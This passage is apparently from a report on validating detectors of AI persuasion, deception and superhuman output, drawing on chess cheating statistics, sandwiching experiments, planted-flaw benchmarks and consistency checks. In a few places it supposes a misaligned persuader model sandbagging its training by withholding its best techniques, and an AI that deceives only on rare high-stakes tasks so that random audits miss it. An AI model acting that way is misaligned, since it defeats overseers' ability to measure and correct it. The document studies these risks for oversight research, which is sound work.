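4. The persuader trains again, this time on people who have the detector's help. Familiar tricks now work less well, so it has to find new ones, which the analyser describes and the detector learns. The cycle continues until the persuader stops finding new techniques.
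5. The developer releases the detector, along with an assistant that has never had the persuader's training.

The detector should then have been exposed to most techniques that the assistant might invent, because a model of the same generation has already deliberately searched for them. Each new generation of models requires repeating the whole process.

This is attractive for validation because the reference standard is whether the statements are true, which doesn't depend on what any rater thinks of the arguments. A tester could hold out a set of true and false statements and have a persuader argue for them to two groups of people, only one of which has the detector. If the detector works, the group that has it should believe fewer of the false statements than the other group, but no fewer of the true ones.

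Suitable statements are hard to find. Facts from science and history are easy to use, but they may reveal only general tricks. Davidson would rather use statements like those the AI makes in its real work, such as why it wrote a piece of code a certain way, and test them on the people who supervise it. He admits that some deception may be too specific to its context for anyone to learn it in advance. In the comments, Wei Dai raised a worry about philosophy, and Lukas Finnveden replied that habits of reasoning that work where answers are known may carry over to topics where they aren't. Dai thought this might help but suspected that philosophical reasoning is partly a different kind of thinking.

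The persuader could also defeat the exercise by holding back its best techniques, if it is misaligned and understands what the training is for. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, compared the project to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If the project finds a trick that works reliably on people, then criminals, advertisers and politicians could use it too, and teaching people to resist it might be harder than learning to use it. Davidson also lists leaks among the risks. He published the plan as a proposal, without experiments, so neither its benefits nor its dangers have been tested.

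### Techniques that favour the truth

Davidson wants the detector to learn about good arguments as well as tricks. He calls a technique asymmetric if it works better for truths than for falsehoods, and symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods. A persuader AI that argues for known truths and known falsehoods provides the data to distinguish the two kinds of technique.

Suppose the persuader uses an emotional anecdote in 60% of its arguments for false statements and 20% of its arguments for true ones. The likelihood ratio is

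*60% ÷ 20% = 3*,

so an anecdote is three times as likely when the statement is false. Now an assistant makes a claim about rail costs, and past checks suggest that 10% of such claims are false. The odds that the claim is false are 1 to 9. If the message contains an anecdote, the odds become

*(1 ÷ 9) × 3 = 1 ÷ 3*,

which is a probability of 25%. If the message instead contains a calculation that the reader can follow, and the persuader used those for 10% of false statements and 40% of true ones, the ratio is 0.25. The odds fall to 1 to 36, or a probability of about 3%.

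The anecdote may move readers by the same amount whether the statement is true or false. It is still evidence of falsehood here, because a persuader arguing for a true statement has better arguments available and needs anecdotes less often. If arguments for true and false statements used anecdotes equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the minister could learn nothing about the costs from the anecdote.

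A detector can combine several features by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the features are independent given whether the statement is true. Suppose 10% of statements are false, and the detector counts "emotional anecdote" and "emotional vocabulary" as separate warnings with a ratio of 3 each. When both appear, it will put the probability of falsehood at 50%. If the two nearly always occur together, the correct probability is still close to the 25% that one warning would give.

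The ratios can also change once a model has a reason to avoid flags. Davidson expects the training to settle into a contest in which the persuader uses truth-favouring techniques when it can and imitates them when it can't. A calculation with invented figures looks much like a genuine one until somebody checks the figures. To tell them apart, the detector may need the knowledge of transport economics that the rater lacked. Even a perfect detector of this kind would estimate whether a claim is likely to be false, not how persuasive it is. It would correctly not flag an accurate message, however many people the message persuaded.

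### What human checks add

Davidson insists on descriptions that people can understand because people can then check the detector's work. A reviewer who can't find a technique herself can often confirm it once the detector points it out. One of his examples is an argument that uses "important" in two slightly different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

If a reviewer examines 100 randomly chosen flags and finds the technique in 90 of them, the detector's precision for that technique is about 90%. She also has to read unflagged messages to find what the detector misses, which is harder when the technique is rare. If 1% of the unflagged messages contain it, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is below 10%. Davidson, discussing a similar check on AI debates, warns that random samples of this size would probably miss an AI that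 deceives people only on rare, high-stakes tasks. However many messages the reviewer reads, she can only confirm that the technique is there, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

Some signs of deception may be too complicated for people to understand. Davidson suggests training opaque detectors to separate deceptive from honest AIs directly, which might catch manipulation that the other detectors miss. But these detectors wouldn't name a technique, so nobody could check an individual flag by reading the message. A tester could still measure a detector's errors on statements whose truth is known, but this would show little about topics where nobody knows the answers.

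If the persuader happened to write longer replies when arguing for false statements about history, an opaque detector might learn to flag length. It could then do well on every history test and still flag long, careful explanations of railway finance. A reviewer would notice the mistake after reading a few flagged messages if the detector named the techniques it found, but might never notice it if the detector were opaque.

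### Reading the model's activations

As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A detector can read these instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b*,

where the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are weights and *b* is a constant. The weights come from examples with known labels, such as runs in which the model argued for a statement known to be false and runs in which it argued for a true one.

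Davidson suggests that detectors could combine signs inside the model with signs in its behaviour, and that his persuader training would supply the labelled examples. He offers this as a direction for research and reports no results. He also thought it unclear how well researchers could read models' internal states by the time AI reaches human level. There is little evidence on persuasion. The failure of Wen's probe is a reason for caution, but that probe looked for flawed code, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a detector would work on political arguments.

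A probe also couldn't determine from a model's activations whether the model will persuade, because that depends on the reader. The activations might show that the model is arguing for something it represents as false, or that it is trying to change the reader's mind. But a model could try hard and convince nobody, or change many minds with an honest answer to a question about trains. A probe therefore seems better suited to detecting deception than to measuring persuasiveness, and its labels have to match that aim. Using a probe also requires access to the model, which the developer has but the ministry receiving the message probably doesn't.

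Davidson describes another way to test a model's reasons, which he calls cross-examination. It doesn't require reading activations. Suppose the assistant recommends the rail line and gives a favourable cost study as its reason. The developer restores a copy of the assistant to the moment before it wrote the message and replaces the study with one that predicts a large loss. If the copy still recommends the line just as strongly, the study was probably not the real reason. The developer would need to change one thing at a time, and to repeat each test many times because a model's answers vary from run to run. Like a probe, the method could reveal a hidden motive, but measuring the message's effect on the minister would still require human readers.

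## Detecting unusually high quality and checking it against hidden answers

A detector for quality can work by comparison. It grades an output, subtracts the grade its source would normally achieve, and raises a flag if the difference is too large to put down to chance:

*z = (observed quality − expected quality) ÷ standard error*.

The standard error is the typical size of chance differences, so a z of 3 means a result three standard errors above expectation. The method needs a measure of quality that is better than the rater's judgement, and a record of what is normal. Both are available in chess, where authorities have relied on such a comparison in cheating cases since 2017, but both are often missing for AI output.

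### Chess players who play too well

A chess engine is a program that analyses positions and recommends moves. The FIDE Ethics Commission's *Motivation*, which gives the international chess federation's reasons for two 2017 verdicts, put the playing-strength ratings of the best engines at 3,000 to 3,400 and that of the best human at about 2,830. An engine fits on a phone, so a player can consult one in secret. The arbiter supervising the game is like the rater of an AI output, since she often can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant. However, she can check the move against an engine's analysis.

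Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, built his detection method on this. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, wanted an engine far enough ahead of the best humans to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. The guide doesn't have to be perfect. Engines disagree about many positions, and only for endings with few pieces have computers worked out the right answer in every case. (A tester can also partly check an engine without knowing the best move, for example by seeing whether it gives mirror-image positions the same value.)

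The simplest measure is how often a player chooses the engine's favourite move. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, gives the expected share as 39% for a player rated 1400, about 50% near 2100 and 61% at 2800. Suppose a player rated 2100 faces 200 positions and agrees with the engine in 124 of them, or 62%. The expected number is 100. If each position is like a coin toss, the standard error is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so

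*z = (124 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 3.4*.

An honest player would do this well about once in 2,900 attempts, and 62% is more than Regan expects from a world-class player. But he notes that prize-giving FIDE events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, and among 100,000 honest results, chance alone would give about 35 with a z of 3.4 or more.

Some positions have an obvious best move, so they aren't really coin tosses. Suppose an honest 2100 player always finds the obvious moves and agrees with the engine in 37.5% of other positions. If 40 of the 200 positions are obvious, the expected total is still 100, but the standard error falls and z rises to 3.9. If 80 are obvious, the expected total is 125, and the player's 124 is ordinary.

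Regan's full test therefore estimates the probability of agreement for each position separately. It starts from the engine's values for all the possible moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill, which normally come from the player's rating. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) writes the resulting score as

*z = (Σm − Σr) ÷ √Σr(1 − r)*,

where *r* is the probability that an honest player of this strength picks the engine's move, *m* is 1 if the player did pick it and 0 if not, and Σ means the sum over all positions. The official method combines this with two similar scores, one that also counts moves as good as the engine's favourite and one for the average size of the player's errors.

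An accusation during the 2006 world chess championship match shows what happens without the adjustment. Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik, Topalov's opponent, of cheating because about 78% of Kramnik's moves in the first five games matched an engine's. The FIDE Ethics Commission said that most of the relevant moves were completely forced, and that several other positions had more than one equally good move. It sanctioned both Topalov and his manager for making an unsubstantiated accusation.

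The full analysis takes hours per game, so Regan first runs a faster screening test that uses broad averages. When he follows up a high screening score, he most often finds that the player faced unusually forcing positions, and the score drops. AI developers could do the same, running a fast detector on every output and a slower one on the outputs it flags.

### Where chess sets the threshold

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the threshold at a z of 5.00 for games played in person and 4.25 for games played online. Chance produces a z of 5 about once in 3.5 million honest results and a z of 4.25 about once in 100,000. Above the threshold, officials presume that the player cheated, and the player has to show otherwise. A z of 2.50 is enough to support a case that has other evidence, such as suspicious behaviour. The invented player's z of 3.4 is below both thresholds, so it would count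 against the player only alongside other evidence, such as a phone found by an arbiter.

The online threshold is lower because online cheating is much more common. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) puts the rate at 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for in-person chess and 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 online. If 10 of 100,000 in-person players cheated and all 10 scored above 3.4, about 45 players would be flagged, and about 35 of them would be honest.

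### How Regan validated the method

Honest games are plentiful, so false alarms are fairly easy to study. Regan combined games from different people to make what he calls "Frankenstein players", then ran millions of randomised trials to check that their scores followed the bell curve. *CSE702 Week 6A*, notes for his graduate seminar at the University at Buffalo, acknowledges the objection that games by different people are more independent of one another than games by one person. Regan therefore also checked the scores in large real tournaments.

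The seminar notes include a check on 28,176 positions from a 2024 tournament in Cambridge. Regan's model, fitted to those games, predicted that players would choose the engine's second favourite move 17.7% of the time, and they chose it 18.0% of the time. The model was much less accurate on some measures it was not designed for. Players captured a piece in 27.6% of the positions where they could, against a predicted 22.0%. On those figures, a test that counted captures would give a typical honest player a z of about 3 after 200 positions. Players may prefer to capture, or the model may be wrong about captures. Either way, scores that follow a bell curve on one measure may not follow one on another.

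Missed cheats are harder to study because few cases are certain. The University at Buffalo describes the pre-pandemic evidence as little more than anecdotes and says there is still little for in-person games. The known cases are at least encouraging. Ivan Tetimov scored 4.71 in a tournament where he spent two hours with his thumb over one ear, then refused to let the arbiter inspect it. The Ethics Commission said it might have acquitted him without the statistics. Arcangelo Ricciardi scored between 3.7 and 4.9 on Regan's three tests, and arbiters found wires under his shirt leading to a small box. The commission also called an independent mathematician, Mark Watkins, to verify Regan's evidence. Time magazine reports that another player, Igors Rausis, confessed in 2019 when confronted with Regan's data.

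But Tetimov and Ricciardi had already attracted suspicion, so their cases are weak evidence of how many careful cheats the method misses. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a little well-timed help can affect results disproportionately. If the 2100 player consulted an engine in only 10 of the 200 positions, the expected number of matches would rise from 100 to 105, a z of about 0.7, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch.

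### Using the comparison on AI output

Software is probably the closest equivalent to chess, because hidden tests can grade a program that the rater doesn't understand. Suppose one version of a model solves half of a large set of coding problems, and the next solves 124 of 200 similar ones. If the old success rate is known precisely, z is again 3.4. This is good evidence that the model has improved, but not that its programs are too good for raters to judge.

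The meaning of a flag depends on where the expected value comes from. In chess, *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* describes two baselines, the play of people in general and the player's own history. If the baseline were an AI's own history, a poor model that became average would be flagged, though any programmer could judge its work. A model that had always been beyond its raters would have a z of about zero, so it would not be flagged. For a flag to mean that an output is above the rater ceiling, the baseline has to come from people. One candidate is the highest level of work that these raters have judged correctly.

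The tasks also have to be comparable. A model may look brilliant because its users asked easy questions, just as a chess player may look brilliant in a series of forced positions. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 9+* explains that Regan estimates a player's strength by fitting a virtual player to their games and working out how it would perform on 150 fixed reference games, rather than relying directly on the errors in the player's own games. An AI developer can instead give every model the same set of tasks.

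A bigger difficulty is that the chess method needs a long series of moves, because a single move that matches the engine's could be chance. A detector built the same way could flag a model or a batch of its answers, but not a single message. To flag one output, it would need a finer measure than right or wrong, such as how much faster a program runs than the fastest human-written program for the same task. *Chess Signatures of Play* also points out that adding up the matches discards information about which positions the player got right. A player who finds only the hardest moves and misses easy ones may get an ordinary total, and so may an AI with one extraordinary skill.

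### Answers that only the tester has

Nothing like a chess engine exists to check most AI output, so a tester has to get the correct answers another way and hide them from the raters. The tester can then use those answers to see where the raters go wrong and whether the detector flags those errors.

Suppose 20 people each judge whether an AI's answer to a question is correct, and the tester knows that it is. If 18 of them say it is correct, the answer is within their ability to judge. If only 10 do, they did no better than guessing, and a detector of output beyond rater judgement should flag the answer. Repeating this for several hundred questions, including some with wrong answers, gives a reference standard based on measured failures of judgement rather than on the judgements themselves.

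The hidden answers can come from experts who know more than both the raters and the AI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed such experiments in 2021. She called them sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who check the result. In a well-known 2022 example by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone.

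This looked like good news for human oversight, since people seemed able to tell when to trust the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found a less impressive explanation for part of it. On exam-style questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model at all. They may just have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

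A calculation shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions with four options and guesses the others, for a score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she scores

*0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82%*,

which beats both without her having checked a single argument. On questions so hard that she knows none of the answers, she would score 70%, exactly the same as the model.

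The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. On a second set of questions, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Simple deference is less likely to explain the gains on those questions, since people couldn't have known many of the answers beforehand.

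### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right. People who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both options got 73%.

Participants had much more time in the main experiment, in which 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and then gave final probabilities. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half the participants also got a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

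The participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research per person, both groups did roughly as well as someone who accepted all of them.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people also became more confident in its answer after their research. They moved further towards its correct answers than its incorrect ones, so the research had some value. But many took the lack of an obvious contradiction as confirmation. "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer", wrote one participant whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown. The lists of questions may not have been good enough to help. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

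Recchia and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions about oversight from these results. They tested simple methods on non-experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The results still offer two practical lessons for testing a detector. People who produce reference labels should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Any method meant to help raters should have to beat a policy of always agreeing with the AI, a baseline that is easy to forget when the method is compared only with unaided people.

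### Planted flaws

A tester can also know the answer in advance by inserting the error. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), is a collection of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and described the errors in the others. Some errors arose naturally, as in the medical set, where a language model answered questions chosen because it was likely to get them wrong. For one set of graduate-level science questions, experts introduced errors deliberately by writing flawed versions of correct solutions.

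The team asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to say whether each solution was flawed, and if so, to identify the flaw. These are some results for the second task, where the comparison is with human experts:

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
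| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% |

The 34% comes from a single clinician and the surgery figure from a majority vote of three, which may partly explain the large gap between them. But a developer who asked one doctor to check medical answers would be relying on someone who usually couldn't say what was wrong with a flawed answer. A detector that finds flaws experts miss is possible, at least on this material, and newer models presumably do better.

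Recchia and colleagues also found that recognising a flawed solution and identifying the flaw are different skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was clearly worse at identifying the flaws. A tester who only counts correct verdicts could therefore approve a detector that reacts to something unrelated to the flaw, such as an awkward sentence left by the person who inserted the flaw.

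Planted flaws may also differ from the errors that matter, because an expert who changes one step of a proof may not introduce the same kind of error as an AI trained to win approval. A flaw that everyone notices does not show the limits of human judgement, so the tester still has to show the solutions to raters and keep the cases where they miss the flaw. The study also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which could favour descriptions written in certain ways.

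### Proofs, programs and forecasts

Some hidden answers come from a machine or from later events. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, the theorem as stated is almost certainly true, even if the rater doesn't understand it. A tester could give raters the ordinary written version of each proof, ask which ones are sound, and compare both their answers and the detector's with the proof assistant's result. The main risk is that the formal statement may differ from what the written version claims. The check also doesn't measure other aspects of quality, such as whether the theorem is interesting or the proof elegant.

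Hidden tests can take the place of hidden answers when the output is a program. In Wen's experiment, they caught errors that the evaluators' own tests had missed. They are a less complete check, though, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought of.

Forecasting questions have answers that nobody knows at the time of rating, so the answers can't leak. The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an assistant gives a 70% probability that a new rail line will open on schedule, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the line opens on time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

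A single forecast shows very little, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Suppose the true chance of every event is 70%, and the assistant always says 70% while a panel of people always says 60%. The assistant's average score is better by 0.01, but the difference on a single question varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Its lead would reach two standard errors only after roughly 340 resolved questions. A test could gather that many from questions that resolve within weeks, but a twenty-year forecast of a rail line's finances can't help test a detector now.

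### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some questions, no single person knows enough to answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists to rule out answers in their own fields instead. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart problem. They use many of these exclusions to estimate how often an AI is right, without knowing the correct answer to any particular question.

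The calculation is short if each question has a fixed list of options and the specialists rule out one wrong option at random. An AI's correct answers never match the excluded option, and its wrong answers match it once in every (number of options − 1) cases. Therefore

*accuracy = 1 − (number of options − 1) × share of the AI's answers ruled out*.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions with five options each, and the specialists rule out the AI's answer to 80 of them. Its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.08, or 68%. The standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 if the tester knew all the answers, so an equally precise estimate takes about 5.4 times as many exclusions as full answers. Yin and colleagues also derive ways to combine a few full answers with many exclusions. They report that the method works for evaluating language models and that exclusions can also help to improve an AI system.

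The estimate will overstate the AI's accuracy if the specialists mostly exclude options that no good model would choose, because they will then rarely exclude the AI's wrong answers. The method also gives an average over many questions. It could show that a detector's flagged answers are right more often than its unflagged ones, but it would leave most individual answers unlabelled.

### When the experts' labels are wrong

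All the designs that use experts assume that the experts are right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *DeepFact*, using research reports written by AI. They recruited specialists who had published in their fields, had AI systems write reports on questions the specialists had chosen, and asked the specialists to check important claims. Among these claims, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be true or false. A few were true and had a clear source, but most were sentences to which the researchers had added a realistic error, such as reversing cause and effect.

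The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the main test set contained a planted error. The specialists must have accepted many false sentences about their own subjects, even though they had reported high confidence and knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full payment.

Huang and colleagues respond with a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI agent checks the same claims and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the current label. A specialist compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label and chooses the better-supported label. The researchers then score the agent against the revised labels. After three rounds of audits with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%.

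The published breakdown implies that, in the first round, the agent was correct in about 73% of cases and the specialists, after seeing its evidence, in about 80%. The specialists accepted the agent's correction in four-fifths of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in more than four-fifths of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on confirmation bias, where people who saw an AI's answer did no better than the AI. Unlike the freelancers, the specialists knew the subject, had already committed to their own answers, and could compare two sets of reasons. The studies differ in too many other ways to say which of these advantages mattered most, but the comparison supports using an AI to challenge experts' labels more than using it to guide non-experts.

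However, the audits start from disagreement, so they can't find errors that both sides share. In about 11% of cases in the first round, the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and the specialist corrected none of these. Huang and colleagues found more of these shared errors by bringing in stronger agents, but if a tester's detector resembles those agents, the labels could be biased in its favour. Huang and colleagues also expect AI agents to do most of the future auditing, which would make the labels depend even more on AI judgement, but they plan to bring experts back whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels.

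Faulty labels also seem to have made Huang and colleagues' own fact-checking agent look worse than it is. It agreed with the labels in an older set of scientific claims 84.6% of the time. An audit of the disagreements raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%, because many of its apparent errors were problems with the labels. This estimate may be too high, since an audit that covers only disagreements can raise a score but never lower it. To get a fair estimate, the tester should also audit a random sample of cases where the detector and the labels agree.

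The collection of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time. About two-thirds of the effort on the test set went into the first round of labels, and later rounds took less because they needed experts only for disputed claims. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) takes a similar approach to medicine. A language model reviewed 1,047 labels for medical calculations five times each and marked a label as a likely error if at least four of the five reviews disagreed with it. Physicians then examined selected cases.

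### Tasks that have no answer

Every test described so far needs a task with a known answer, even if the rater doesn't know it. Developers most want a detector for tasks where nobody knows the answer, such as advising whether a country should build high-speed rail. To rely on the detector there, they have to assume that whatever it learned to recognise in surgery or programming also indicates unusually high quality in policy advice.

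That assumption is already doubtful between subjects that do have answers. In Recchia and colleagues' collection, o3-mini was among the better models at identifying errors in science solutions but did very poorly on law. The law set was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but testing only on science would not have revealed it.

A detector can also pass a test that has known answers by using a method that fails on tasks without them. If it can already produce the correct diagnosis, perhaps because the question comes from a public exam, it can reject a solution that gives a different diagnosis without following the reasoning. A policy recommendation has no known conclusion to compare with, so the detector would have to judge the reasoning. The closest case in the collection is the set of arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Both the best model and the experts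 usually failed to identify the problem in these arguments.

Even a checker that searches widely is limited by what people have already found out. Huang and colleagues' agent compares claims with the published literature, and they acknowledge that it can't run a new experiment when published findings are missing or contradictory. An AI whose work was ahead of human experts would often make claims that those findings can't settle, and such a checker might mark a correct discovery as unsupported.

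A tester can measure part of the problem by building the detector on medical and programming questions and testing it on legal ones. A large drop in accuracy would be a warning against using it on rail policy. A small drop would be encouraging, but a legal question with an agreed answer is still more like a medical question than like a choice between fast trains and better buses.

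## Testing a detector when no correct answer is available

When a task has no known answer, a tester can still check whether a detector's verdicts are consistent with each other and with those of other detectors. Under strong assumptions, the tester can also estimate each detector's accuracy from how often the detectors agree.

### Judgements that can't all be right

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of judgements that can't all be correct. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives it 40% instead, at least one forecast is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which.

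They first tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Some changes to a position can't affect who should win, so the rating should stay the same. This is how often it didn't:

| Change to the position | Ratings more than 0.25 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 0.2% | 0.03% |
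| Play the only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The failures were rare, but some were large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it. The two estimates should have been equal, so at least one was wrong by 34 points or more. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so a random test may make a system look safer than it is.

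GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were much less consistent when they forecast future events. The table shows how often they broke four rules by a wide margin, which Fluri and colleagues set at more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
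| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large violations that appeared after rewording. Both models are old, and newer ones are presumably more consistent, but GPT-4 showed little improvement on the Bayes' rule check, the most complicated of the four.

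The legal tests had a similar result. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and in 5% of cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Another model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

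### Looking for contradictions in a detector

Without correct answers, a tester can still find a detector's minimum error rate by running it on pairs of messages that should get the same verdict. If the detector flags only one of the messages in 12% of the pairs, one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 6% of all its verdicts are wrong. The actual error rate could be much higher, since the detector may be wrong about both messages in all the remaining pairs.

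The tester has to choose rules that suit the target. Rewording the rail message shouldn't change whether its cost figure is right, but it may well change how many readers the message persuades.

| Change to the message | Detector of quality | Detector of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | Same score | Score may change |
| Reorder arguments that don't depend on one another | Same score for correctness | Score may change |
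| Insert a factual error | Score must not rise | No fixed rule |
| Claim the opposite | The chances that the two claims are true can't exceed 100% in total | No fixed rule |
| Swap the names of two fictional towns | Same score | Same score |

Testing a persuasion detector on arguments for both sides of the same question is still useful. Suppose an assistant writes arguments for and against 200 public spending proposals, and the detector flags 30% of the arguments in favour and 10% of those against. The detector may be biased, or the arguments in favour may really be stronger. To find out which, a tester can invent two towns that compete for a station, give them identical facts and swap their names, which should not change the score.

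Developers should hold back some of the rules while developing the detector, because fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't show that the others are gone. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the first rule in the forecasting table fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

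A detector can also be consistent and wrong. One that flags every message containing a number would pass the rewording, reordering and town-name checks but be useless. But Leela's evaluations occasionally contradict each other and it still beats every human, so a few contradictions don't make a detector worse than the raters it is meant to help.

### Nine tests that disagree

Two detectors can each be perfectly consistent and still give different results, so the next step is to compare them. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine persuasion tests on fifteen models, and the results show how little such tests can agree. In one test, a model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it tries to make a second model say a secret codeword without noticing. In a third, it rewrites a text to make it more persuasive.

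The eight reliable tests had an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.25 with each other (1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated orders and −1 opposite orders). No two tests correlated above 0.73. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Fifteen models is a fairly small sample, and the 95% interval for the average correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.50, but even 0.50 would be modest for tests of one ability.

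Noise lowers these correlations, as it does when a tester compares a detector's scores with averages from a few readers. The researchers corrected for it in the same way, but with the reliabilities of both tests, because both rankings are noisy:

*corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)*.

They estimated a test's reliability by splitting its items at random into two halves and comparing the scores that the models got on each half. The eight tests had reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99. For the two least reliable, at 0.82 and 0.90, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes

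*0.25 ÷ √(0.82 × 0.90) ≈ 0.29*.

The average over all pairs was also 0.29, even with a pessimistic estimate of each test's reliability. A common benchmark for two measures of the same thing is 0.7. If the reliabilities had been only 0.4, the same 0.25 would have become 0.63, and noise could plausibly have explained most of the disagreement.

Refusals, which the researchers scored as zero, explain some of the disagreement. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from Claude Fable 5.1's refusal to play any of the codeword games.

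This correction misses models that decline indirectly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by correcting false claims instead of supporting them. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, that test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. A detector built on a language model may also refuse to judge a message about a topic such as terrorism. If the tester records the refusal as "not flagged", two detectors with the same ability may appear to disagree.

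### What agreement can prove

Weak agreement proves that the tests can't all be good measures of the same thing. The size of the problem can be worked out, because if *k* tests have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average correlation with any single quantity can be no higher than

*√((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)*.

For eight tests and the corrected average of 0.29, the tests' average correlation with persuasiveness can't exceed about 0.62, whatever persuasiveness really is. One of the tests may still be excellent, but the correlations among them don't show which one.

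The disagreement also seems greater among tests of manipulation than among tests of rational persuasion. The three manipulation tests had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.56 for the five tests of rational persuasion. With so few tests, this difference could be due to chance. But it would make sense if the manipulation tests partly measure a model's willingness to manipulate, which differs from task to task.

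Strong agreement between two tests proves less, because they can agree for the wrong reason. The test about eating less meat correlated at 0.56 with a test that asked models to win support for opinions on social and political issues. The correlation fell to −0.01 after Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following could predict. The two tests had agreed because both ranked the more capable models higher.

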